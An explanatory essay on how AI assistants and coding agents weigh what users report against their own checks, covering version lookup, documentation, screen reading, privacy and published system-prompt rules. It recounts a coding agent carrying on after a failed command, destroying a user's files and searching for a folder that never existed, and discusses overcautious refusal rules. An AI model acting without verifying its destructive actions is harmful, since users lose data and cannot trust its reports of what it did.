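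None of these trials used the telecom tasks, so the participants never had to inspect or repair a device. On those tasks, real customers might do worse than the simulated one by a wider margin, because they would have to find the settings as well as describe the problem. Suppose a repair needs five steps from the customer and a real person gets each one wrong 5% of the time. An agent that solves 98% of the tasks with a customer who makes no mistakes would then solve about 76%, if it never noticed the mistakes. An agent that asked what the status bar showed after each step could catch many of them, but *τ²-Bench* does little to reward such checks, because its simulated customer rarely makes these mistakes.

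## When should the model look for itself?

A model with direct access to a system can see details that a user may leave out, like the SIM warning in the *τ²-Bench* repair, and its checks take very little of the user's time. Asking the user for the NumPy version took a whole turn, so it was worthwhile only if the model was less than 67% sure of the version. If running a command takes the user the equivalent of 0.02 turns, the same formula raises that threshold to 99.3%. So an agent with access should check nearly everything its code depends on, even things it is fairly sure of.

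### Before the agent writes any code

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to add a calculation of the area under a curve to a Python project. The right function is `np.trapz` or `np.trapezoid`, depending on the NumPy version.

The agent starts with the project's lock file. Most projects list the packages they need, often loosely (`numpy>=1.26` allows every later version), and many also have a lock file that gives the exact version of each. Here the lock file gives NumPy 2.4.0, which is the version the project should have but may not be the one on the computer. If a colleague updated the lock file this morning and the user hasn't reinstalled since, the old copy is still there.

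The agent therefore also runs the one-line command that prints NumPy's version and folder. Suppose the output is 1.26.4 and a folder belonging to the computer's general-purpose Python. The agent can tell from the folder that it ran the command outside the project's environment, which explains the mismatch. It runs the command again inside that environment and gets 2.4.0. An agent that printed only the version number might have decided that the project was out of date and started upgrading it.

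Next, the agent opens the documentation of the copy it has found. Python's `help(np.trapezoid)` prints the description that came with the installed package, so the text matches the version. The same request for `np.trapz` fails because version 2.4 no longer has it. The description also lists the arguments, which the models in LibEvoBench tended to mix up between versions. The heights of the curve come first and their positions second. If the positions are missing, the spacing between points defaults to 1.

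The agent writes the call only now, and tries it on a case with a known answer. The area under the line y = x between 0 and 1 is 0.5. Given the heights 0, 0.5 and 1 and the matching positions, `np.trapezoid` returns 0.5. If the agent had left out the positions, the call would have returned 1.0 without an error.

The whole sequence takes a handful of commands and no effort from the user.

### How much does matching documentation help?

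The largest reported gains come from two companies that tested their own products, so the exact figures warrant some caution. Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* describes tests on Next.js, the company's framework for building websites. The tests focused on Next.js 16 features that were missing from the models' training data.

Vercel compared two ways of supplying the documentation. One was a skill, a package of instructions and reference material that an agent can open when it decides the package is relevant. The other was AGENTS.md, a text file in the project folder that is in the agent's context on every turn.

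| What the agent had | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| No documentation | 53% |
| Documentation as a skill | 53% |
| The skill, plus an instruction to use it | 79% |
| Index of the documentation in AGENTS.md | 100% |

The AGENTS.md file held an 8-kilobyte index of documentation pages stored in a local folder, with an instruction to prefer those pages to the model's training data. A set-up command detects the project's Next.js version, downloads the documentation for that version and writes the index. Matching the version also protects people on old versions, since a model may otherwise suggest a new function that their copy doesn't have.

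A score of 100% doesn't show that an agent will always succeed, because the test may have had only 19 tasks. All the published pass rates fit that number (53% is 10 out of 19, and 79% is 15). An agent that succeeds 85% of the time would still pass every task in about 5% of tests that size. The gain over 53% is too large to be luck, but it was measured on features the models had never seen, and the agents would have had less to gain on older ones.

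Google tested Gemini models on 117 requests for code involving its own Gemini programming interface (Schmid and McDonald, 2026, *Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills*). It gave the models a skill that lists the current models and software development kits and links to the documentation. Without the skill, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Flash each passed 6.8% of the requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 28.2% to 96.6% with the skill, according to The Decoder's *Google's new Gemini API Agent Skill patches the knowledge gap*. The older Gemini 2.5 models gained much less.

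These scores show whether the model chose a current Google software kit over an old one, not whether its code worked. Vercel did build and test the code the agents wrote. Ashik and colleagues, who had no product of their own in the test, also found a substantial gain from documentation, but the models they tested often misused it.

Documentation copied into a project can go out of date. Schmid and McDonald point out that users have to update skills by hand, and that an old skill could eventually do "more harm than good". It is better to ship the documentation inside the package, so that every upgrade updates the documentation along with the code. Next.js has done this since version 16.2, and its guide describes instructions to read the bundled pages as the default from version 16.3.

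### When the model doesn't look

The second row of the table shows no gain because the agents never used the skill in 56% of Vercel's test cases, although it was available and the task called for it. An explicit instruction to use it raised use to over 95%, but the results depended on the wording. When agents were told that they must open the skill, they read the documentation first and paid less attention to the project. In one test they wrote the new page correctly but missed a necessary change to the project's configuration file. Agents that were told to explore the project first got both right.

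An index that is always in the context works even when the agent doesn't suspect that its knowledge is out of date. Next.js gives this as the reason for adding AGENTS.md to new projects by default.

Chatbots with web search have this problem too. On 3 January 2026 the United States captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later *Wired* asked several chatbots about it, and ChatGPT replied that it hadn't happened. *Wired* attributed such answers to knowledge cutoffs, and the cutoff for that version of ChatGPT was September 2024. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, disputes this. The Tow Center gave ChatGPT the same prompt on 5 January, and it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is very unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center attributes the earlier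 error to the decision about whether to search.

One repeated prompt can't show how often this happens, and by 5 January there was far more news to find. But the explanation is convincing, because a model with the same cutoff gave both answers. Searches cost money and slow the reply, so companies use automatic systems to decide which questions need one, and they don't publish how those systems work. Perplexity, another chatbot in Wired's test, also denied the capture and suggested that claims about it probably came from misinformation. A Perplexity spokesperson said the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so put less computing power into it.

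A question about software gives such a system even fewer signs that it needs to search. "Where is the Backup setting?" seems to have a permanent answer, whereas a president's capture is obviously news. If the system does search the web, it will tend to find pages about the latest version, which may not be the user's, so the model still needs the version number to tell which pages apply.

### When the model looks and misreads

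In November 2025 Microsoft published an advertisement for Copilot, its assistant for Windows, in which a YouTuber asks for bigger text. Copilot can see the screen in such sessions if the user allows it. Windows Central's *Baffling Microsoft ad shows Copilot AI incorrectly identifying Windows 11 setting* reports that Copilot led the YouTuber to the scaling control, which enlarges everything on the screen, although Windows has a separate setting for text size. When the YouTuber asked which percentage to choose, Copilot recommended 150%, which was already selected. The YouTuber chose 200% instead.

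The scaling control was a poor match for the request, but a model could make that mistake without seeing the screen. The model also failed to use what was on the screen when it recommended 150%, since "bigger" required a value above the current one. Windows marks one scaling value as recommended for each display, so the model may have read that label and missed which value was selected. Windows Latest's *Microsoft's Copilot ad deleted after realizing Copilot made mistakes in the demo* (2025) reports that Microsoft removed the advertisement after people pointed out the error.

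Antonio G. Di Benedetto of The Verge spent a week asking Copilot the questions from Microsoft's advertisements. Pixel Envy's *Testing Microsoft’s Copilot Ads* quotes him as saying that it got things wrong "time after time". According to Slashdot's *'Talking To Windows' Copilot AI Makes a Computer Feel Incompetent'*, Copilot kept misreading clearly visible scores in a spreadsheet. Users who have shared their screen have good reason to expect that the assistant can read it, so these errors are harder for them to anticipate than a wrong menu path that the assistant gives from memory.

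This test is a year old, and Copilot has changed since. *Copilot is about to become Windows 11's AI tech support* (Endicott, 2026) reports a November 2026 demonstration in which Copilot diagnosed a fault on a PC. The feature, which Microsoft calls local PC diagnostics, will be available only on Copilot+ PCs, Microsoft's name for computers with hardware for running AI (Allan, 2026, *Hey Copilot, Outlook.com isn't working. Can you fix that?*). Microsoft's own demonstration can't show how reliable the feature will be.

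Agents can avoid some misreadings by getting the information as text. *OpenGCUA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for agents that operate a whole computer. A program can't directly query a screenshot to learn whether a button is active or what a field contains, because a screenshot is only a picture. Many applications also provide an accessibility tree, mainly for screen readers, which is a structured list of a window's elements with their names and current values. An agent that read the scaling value from this list would get "150%" as text.

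Zhou and colleagues measured how agents perform when they have more than the screen to work with. They used 82 computer tasks from the OSWorld-v2 benchmark and gave partial credit for partly finished work. In the middle column below, the agent could also run commands. In the last column, it could write programs that combine commands with clicks, and could choose when to look at the screen.

| Model | Screen only | Screen and commands | Full system |
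|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 60.7 | 65.7 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 46.9 | 57.2 | 64.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 29.6 | 55.8 | 64.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 28.0 | 50.9 | 57.7 |

The models that did worst with the screen alone gained the most from being able to run commands. Better information explains only part of that gain, because commands also make changes more reliably than a series of clicks. Still, a model that can run a command to find the version number has little reason to read it from a screenshot.

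### The folder that was never there

An agent's beliefs about what is on the disk can also become wrong while it works. A product manager, Anuraag Gupta, asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, to rename a folder and move its contents into a new subfolder. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* dates the incident to 21 July 2025. WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) retells Gupta's own analysis of what went wrong.

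The agent correctly noted that it couldn't rename a folder it was working in, and proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked and moved the files one at a time to a destination that did not exist.

On Windows, moving a file to a nonexistent folder renames the file. Say the folder was to be called `new`. The first move renamed the first file `new`, and each later move overwrote it with the next file, until only the last file was left. Gupta couldn't find the folder and asked the agent to undo the move, so the agent looked for the files in a folder that had never existed.

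According to Gupta, the agent skipped a "read-after-write" check, which means looking at the result of a change before relying on it. Listing the parent folder after the first command would have shown that `new` wasn't there. A check after the first move would also have been soon enough, because the first file had a new name but its contents were intact. The loss began with the second move, and by the end all but one of the files were gone, so a single check then would have been too late to save them.

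Zhou and colleagues' system doesn't treat a successfully delivered action as evidence that it had the intended effect. The agent can keep a list of its work in which a change starts as unverified. In one example, it fills in a web form, marks the form as changed but unverified, and updates the entry only after submitting the form and reading the confirmation. The agent makes these entries itself, so they help only if it actually checks the result.

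The check also has to come after the last change. *Antigravity's Python rewrite command emptied dozens of source files* is a user's report about Google's coding tool, posted on the company's forum. The user wants the agent to confirm that it has built the program since its final edit, because a build that succeeded before the damage doesn't show whether the files are intact now. The user also asks for a recoverable copy before any batch of edits and an automatic stop when many files suddenly shrink. Both measures would have limited Gupta's loss too.

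Gupta had more accurate information than the agent, even though the agent had full access to the disk. Gupta had looked for the folder, while the agent was relying on its record of the commands it had sent.

### What the user still knows better

An agent can search the computer it runs on thoroughly without knowing whether that computer is the one with the problem. If a program works on the user's laptop but fails on a company server, the laptop's lock file and NumPy version may be irrelevant. The user knows where the program fails but often doesn't think to mention it, so it is worth asking "Does it fail here or on another machine?" even when the agent can run any command.

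Users also know what has just changed. Logs record many software updates, but they won't show that the user moved the router to another room or borrowed a colleague's charger. They also won't show why somebody made a change. An agent that finds an old version of a package can't tell whether the user forgot to upgrade it or keeps it because something else depends on it.

Most tests give the agent a machine to itself, with only the files it needs. Zhou and colleagues list what is different on a computer that its owner is using:

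- Windows open, close and move while the model is reasoning, so a button may no longer be where the agent saw it.
- The user is working too, and the agent can't assume that every change is the result of its own actions.
- The right file may sit among others with similar names.
- A login may have expired, and only the user can renew it.
- The user may correct or extend the request halfway through.

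Even a screenshot can show the wrong thing. In one shopping task, Qwen3.8-Max was working on an Amazon page in a background window and took a screenshot of the whole desktop. The screenshot showed the window in front, which was a login page for Taobao, a different shop. GPT-6 Astra requested a screenshot of the Amazon page itself. Qwen recovered by bringing the Amazon page forward, which may interrupt the owner on a shared computer.

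The system therefore uses methods that leave the user's mouse and keyboard alone where possible, and coordinates with the user before taking them over. The agent can also ask which of several targets the user means, or request help with a login. Early results on real Macs cover only four tasks. GPT-6 Astra completed all four, Claude Opus 5 and Qwen3.8-Max three each, and two smaller models two each. Four tasks are far too few to rank the models or to show how well any of them shares a computer with a user.

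A coding agent on a laptop can't see what is on the user's other screens, such as an error on their television or a login code on their phone. It has to ask about these, as a chat assistant would.

### Is access worth the loss of privacy?

Coding agents work with the user's own privileges, as *Don’t Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) explains, so they can usually read anything the user can, and they decide which files to open. Whatever an agent reads goes into its context, which is sent to the company that runs the model unless the model runs on the user's own machine. A lock file contains little sensitive information, but a settings file in the same folder may contain database passwords, and a broad search of the home folder for a word in an error message could turn up private letters.

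Phones hold more of this kind of material. *PhoneHarness* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) notes that phone agents can reach contacts, messages, location and accounts. Its benchmark includes 30 exploratory safety tasks, each labelled as safe to do at once, needing confirmation first, or never to be done automatically. The scoring uses a record of what the agent did, so an agent can fail for opening sensitive data it didn't need, however careful its final answer sounds. This is the right thing to measure, because a user who sees only the answer can't tell what the agent read.

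Asking for permission is the usual safeguard, but it uses up the time that access was supposed to save. Fortune (2026) reports that users of Claude Code can choose which actions need their approval, and that some programmers prefer to let agents decide more for themselves, partly for speed. Suppose a diagnosis takes 12 commands and each approval takes the user the equivalent of 0.1 turns. Approving them all takes 1.2 turns, more than answering one question. People who face that many prompts may also stop reading them. It would be better to have one approval cover all commands that only read files in the project folder, and to keep the prompts for private locations and for anything that changes or deletes files.

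Giving the model access also costs money. Zhou and colleagues estimate that GPT-6 Astra cost $18.29 per task on the four Mac tasks, or about 53 cents per model response, while Gemini 3.8 Flash cost 66 cents per task and completed half of them. These were long tasks, such as comparing hotels across several websites. Starting an agent to operate the desktop would be a waste for a single fact that the user can see at a glance.

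Asking the user can also expose private information, since people paste whole logs without reading them. But the user at least has the chance to look first. A model can make that easier by writing a command that prints only the line it needs, so the user can run it and paste back the output. This works well for one or two facts. When a fault needs 20 checks of ordinary program files, most people are better off giving the model access to just the folder that holds them.

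The case for asking the user is stronger when the screen shows private information. If a payment fails on a bank's website, an assistant that can see the page also sees the account balance and recent transactions. Asking the user to read out the error message takes one turn and reveals neither.

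## What do developers tell their models to do?

A developer's instructions partly determine whether an assistant looks at the bank's page itself or asks the user to read out the error. In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, Willison (2026) wrote that Anthropic was the only major AI lab publishing the system prompts for its chat products in April 2026. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, a long description of how it wants its models to behave.

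Even Anthropic publishes only some of what Claude receives. It releases one version of each current model's core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use unpublished versions. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) describes asking Fable 5.1 about a rule missing from its published prompt. The model replied that the rule came from a separate block, one of several that depend on which features are on. So a model may receive rules that are absent from its published prompt.

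### Five rules from April 2026

The prompt that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026 has five rules that bear on user-held evidence.

One instruction covers events after the knowledge cutoff. The prompt gives Claude its cutoff and the current date, and tells it to answer as a well-informed person from the cutoff month would if talking to someone today. If a user mentions a later event, Claude should neither confirm nor deny it, and should suggest turning on web search. This guards against calling real news fake, as Gemini 3 did, and against accepting a false story because the user told it.

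The rule works less well for a user's own system. Suppose someone tells Claude Opus 5 that they have NumPy 2.5 and that `np.row_stack` is gone. That version came out in June 2026, after the model's stated cutoff, so on a literal reading Claude should neither confirm nor deny the report. But the user is looking at the error, so Claude would help more by believing them and using `np.vstack`. Anthropic probably wrote the rule with news in mind, since its example is the current status of elected officials.

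Under another rule in the prompt, Claude should not explain how to use Anthropic's own apps and should send people to the support site instead. The stated reason is that Claude has no access to the documentation and the products may have changed. The rule avoids the kind of trouble Cursor's assistant caused when it gave directions to Cursor's own menus.

The same reason applies to nearly every other product. Claude usually has no documentation for the user's phone either, and the phone's menus may also have changed, but the prompt doesn't tell Claude to hold back on phone directions. Extending the ban to all products would be a mistake, because a menu path Claude remembers is often right and trying it usually does no harm. A milder rule could have Claude name the version its directions are for, which would add a few words.

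Claude must also check for itself whether an image is there, since the user may have forgotten to upload it. This instruction addresses a problem that Asadi and colleagues found when they left images out and models invented descriptions of them.

The remaining two rules are about tools. Anthropic doesn't show Claude every available tool at the start of a chat, so Claude may wrongly tell a user who has connected their calendar that it can't see the calendar. The prompt therefore requires Claude to search for a suitable tool before saying it lacks access. If a tool could supply a missing fact, Claude should also use that tool before asking the user to look the fact up.

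### What has changed since

Anthropic revised the prompts for both Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 on 9 November 2026. The table compares them with the April prompt and with the one for Fable 5.1, drawing on Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) and Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). (The page titles are in Indonesian and German, but the prompts are in English.)

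| Rule | Opus 4.7, April | Opus 4.7, November | Fable 5.1, September | Opus 5, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither confirm nor deny later events | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No instructions for Anthropic's apps | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Check that an attachment is there | Images | Images | Any file | Any file |
| Search for a tool before claiming to lack access | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Use tools before asking the user | Yes | For personal details | No | No |

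The widening from images to files is a clear improvement, since people forget to attach logs as well as screenshots.

The missing tool rules are harder to interpret, because Anthropic may have moved them into the unpublished parts of the prompt. *claude-opus-4.8 and claude-fable-5 claude.ai system prompt diff*, an unofficial comparison of two prompts, includes a rule that Claude must search before answering any factual question about the present-day world, however confident it is. If the copy is accurate, Claude must search even when it doesn't suspect that its information is out of date.

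Alternatively, the newer models may not need the reminder, but a dropped rule is weak evidence of that. When Anthropic removed a ban on words such as "genuinely" from the Opus 4.7 prompt, Willison presumed that the new model no longer overused them. The ban returned in September in the prompt for Fable 5.1.

Fable 5.1 also got a stricter rule about what it recalls from memory, which has no equivalent in the November prompt for Opus 5. It should say so when it gives a web address, figure, name or fact that it can't verify, and say it doesn't know when it has no real basis for an answer. In software help, the rule would put a warning on almost every menu path that Claude gives without seeing the screen. These warnings would be accurate, but people tend to stop reading a warning that appears every time. Claude would help more by warning only about paths it has some reason to doubt.

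All these rules also depend on the model having the right cutoff date. The Opus 5 prompt puts it at the end of May 2026, but Shankar's tests suggested that the model's knowledge becomes sparse around January. If Shankar is right, the prompt encourages Claude to speak confidently about four months for which it has little information.

### Facts added by hand

Anthropic sometimes puts a specific fact into a model's prompt. The prompt for Opus 4.6 stated that Donald Trump was the current president of the United States and gave his inauguration date. Willison explains that without this line the model would deny that Trump was president. Its training data ended too early to confirm this but included his false claim to have won the 2020 election, so a user's true statement resembled that earlier claim.

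The line was gone from the Opus 4.7 prompt in April 2026, and Willison attributes its removal to that model's January 2026 cutoff. But the prompt Anthropic published for Sonnet 4.6 in February already lacked it, although that model's cutoff was August 2025. A little over six months of news about the new administration may have been enough to make the line unnecessary.

A longer notice in the Opus 5 prompt covers the export controls of June 2026. Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 12 June to comply with them, and restored it on 1 July. Willison (2026), who quoted the notice in August, says it is meant to prevent incorrect answers about the episode. The notice gives the dates, links to Anthropic's statement, explains that Claude knows of these events only from the notice, and instructs Claude not to deny that the suspension happened. It also warns that things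 may have changed since, so Claude should search for newer information if it can.

Anthropic also tells Claude not to send people to the helpline of NEDA, an American eating disorder charity, because the line has been permanently disconnected. The instruction was already in the February prompt for Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic kept it for Fable 5.1, whose training data runs to June 2026. It may have been written to cover a gap after the training cutoff, but Anthropic apparently judged that it was still needed with newer data. As with `np.float_`, the likely reason is that many old pages still recommend the helpline and far fewer report that it has closed.

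Anthropic redirects some questions from Fable to Opus 5 as a safeguard, so a user whose screen shows Fable 5.2 may get an answer from Opus 5. Because that model identifies as Opus 5, it might tell the user that they had picked the wrong model. Anthropic therefore tells it in the Opus 5 prompt that the user may have selected Fable and may be confused about the redirection.

These patches work because Anthropic knows in advance what people will ask and what the right answer is, but Anthropic still has to keep updating them. On 1 September, the Fable 5.1 prompt listed four models as Anthropic's most recent: Fable 5.1, Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5. In the Opus 5 prompt of 9 November, Anthropic had replaced three of those names and added Opus 5.5.

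No company could do this for every product its users own. The export-control notice is about 140 words. If Anthropic wrote a note half that length for each of 10,000 products, the notes would total 700,000 words, or more than 900,000 tokens, and would nearly fill a million-token context before the user typed anything. One short note per product also wouldn't cover much, given that NumPy 2.0 alone changed about 100 names.

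### Whose word does Claude take?

The prompts for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 include rules about whom or what to believe in several narrow cases, but no general rule for weighing a user's report of what is on their screen.

| Question | What Claude should rely on | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| When did this song first appear? | Its own knowledge over the user's word | Fable 5.1 |
| Is a file attached? | Its own check, whatever the message implies | Both |
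| Did this happen after the cutoff? | A web search | Both |
| What dose of an over-the-counter medicine can this child take? | The product's label | Opus 5 |
| Which model did the user select? | Possibly a different one from the model answering | Opus 5 |

These choices are mostly sensible. Someone who wants Claude to reproduce song lyrics has a reason to give an early date, because Claude may reproduce only songs first published before 1929, and the true date is public. A user gains nothing by falsely reporting that the Backup item is missing from a menu, and nobody else can see that menu. So the song rule shouldn't extend to what users report about their own phones.

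The medicine rule is a better guide for technical help. If the user gives neither the child's age nor weight, Claude has to ask for both. It should then look for the product's label online and check it against an official copy. If it can't find the label, it must not give a dose from memory, and should refer the user to the label's dosing chart, a pharmacist or the child's doctor. For a prescribed medicine, Claude should follow the prescription label. So Claude asks for the facts only the user has, looks up what is public, and relies on what the user can see when its memory isn't good enough. It should take the same care before telling someone to run a command that could wipe a disk, but it doesn't need to when helping them find a dark mode setting.

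### Act first or ask first?

In April, Anthropic told Opus 4.7 that people who leave out minor details usually want "a reasonable attempt now, not to be interviewed first". Claude should ask first only if it can't answer without the missing information, such as an attachment that isn't there. In the later prompts' gentler version, Claude tries to address even an ambiguous question before asking for clarification. The Opus 5 prompt also limits Claude to one question per response.

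There is a good case for acting first. Most missing details don't change the answer, and people often find it easier to correct a draft than to specify everything in advance. A user may also not know the answer to a clarifying question. The gentler version also lets Claude combine a safe first step with a question.

The case for asking first is strongest when the attempt changes something. Finding and undoing a wrong edit to twenty files takes longer than the minute a user loses reading a wrong paragraph in a chat. By the earlier calculation for when to ask, a model needs more confidence to proceed without asking when a mistake would be more serious. The April rule depends on whether Claude can answer at all, not on how serious a mistake would be.

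A second difficulty is that the model has to judge which details are minor. A model that hasn't learned that `np.trapz` is gone from NumPy 2.4 will treat the version as minor and write the old name. The instruction to act first is therefore least reliable where the model's knowledge is out of date. An instruction to ask more wouldn't solve this by itself, because a model that hasn't learned of the change has no reason to ask about the version.

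The preference for using tools before asking the user also needs a limit. In its November prompt for Opus 4.7, Anthropic tells Claude to search for tools freely and without asking permission. That is reasonable for finding out whether a calendar tool exists, but a user might prefer to be asked before Claude opens the calendar to settle a small ambiguity.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec applies across ChatGPT and OpenAI's service for developers, so it has to be more general than one app's prompt. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describes two relevant changes in its entry for 18 August. One clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which applies when users ask about a package or setting that doesn't exist. The other is a new section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", which applies when models act as if they can see a screen they can't.

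Much depends on which premises count as unsupported. A user who asks "Where is the dark mode setting?" may never have checked that the setting exists. A user who says "The Backup item has gone" has looked, though the statement may conflict just as much with what the model learned in training. A model would be right to question the first premise, but if it treated the second as equally doubtful, it would often be wrong.

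The Spec also ranks instructions by authority. Since September 2025 the order has been root (rules nobody can override in a conversation), system, developer, user and guideline. This ranking determines whose instructions prevail, not whose facts are right. For example, a phone company's support manual might list a Backup item that a customer reports isn't there. The company outranks the customer on what the agent may do, such as whether it can offer a refund. But including the manual in the system prompt doesn't show that the item is on this customer's phone.

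The same update introduced principles for agents that are relevant to acting first. An agent should stay within the scope the user has agreed to, prefer reversible approaches, and minimise and disclose irreversible actions. Unlike Anthropic's April rule, these principles take into account how serious a mistake would be.

### Do the models follow these rules?

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Spec as a public framework for model behaviour, but says that it is partly a target and that OpenAI's models don't yet follow it perfectly. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) measured how well six OpenAI models follow the Spec, using 596 short conversations that each tested one of 225 clauses in the Spec. GPT-5 Thinking graded every response five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and a response counted as compliant if its median grade was 6 or 7.

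| Model | Responses that complied |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The model with the highest score is also the grader. Guo and Wolfe checked the grading rubrics against human labels, which reduces the risk of bias, but a model may still score answers like its own higher. The two-point lead over GPT-5.4 Thinking is within the margin of error. Guo and Wolfe also point out that some of the improvement over GPT-4o reflects changes to the Spec after OpenAI trained that model.

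These results are of little use for user-held evidence. The test averages fewer than three conversations per clause, too few to show how reliably a model follows any one clause. It leaves out images and agents, so it doesn't cover missing screenshots or the choice between running a command and asking the user. It dates from March, five months before OpenAI revised the guidance on premises and limits. Guo and Wolfe give no separate figure for how models treat what users say about their own systems.

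Anthropic has some evidence that its prompts change behaviour, though on another subject. In its safety report on Opus 5, it found that the safety instructions in the claude.ai prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests, compared with the same model without a system prompt. Anthropic could test the rules in this section the same way. It already has hundreds of test prompts with missing attachments, and could run them with and without the sentence about checking for a file.

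Shapira and colleagues found that telling models to resist the user's opinions also made them less willing to follow reliable sources. A rule against confirming recent events might similarly make models reject true reports from users. A fair test would therefore include both made-up news and users who correctly report a version released after the cutoff, and would count how often the model accepts the correct reports and gives instructions that work.
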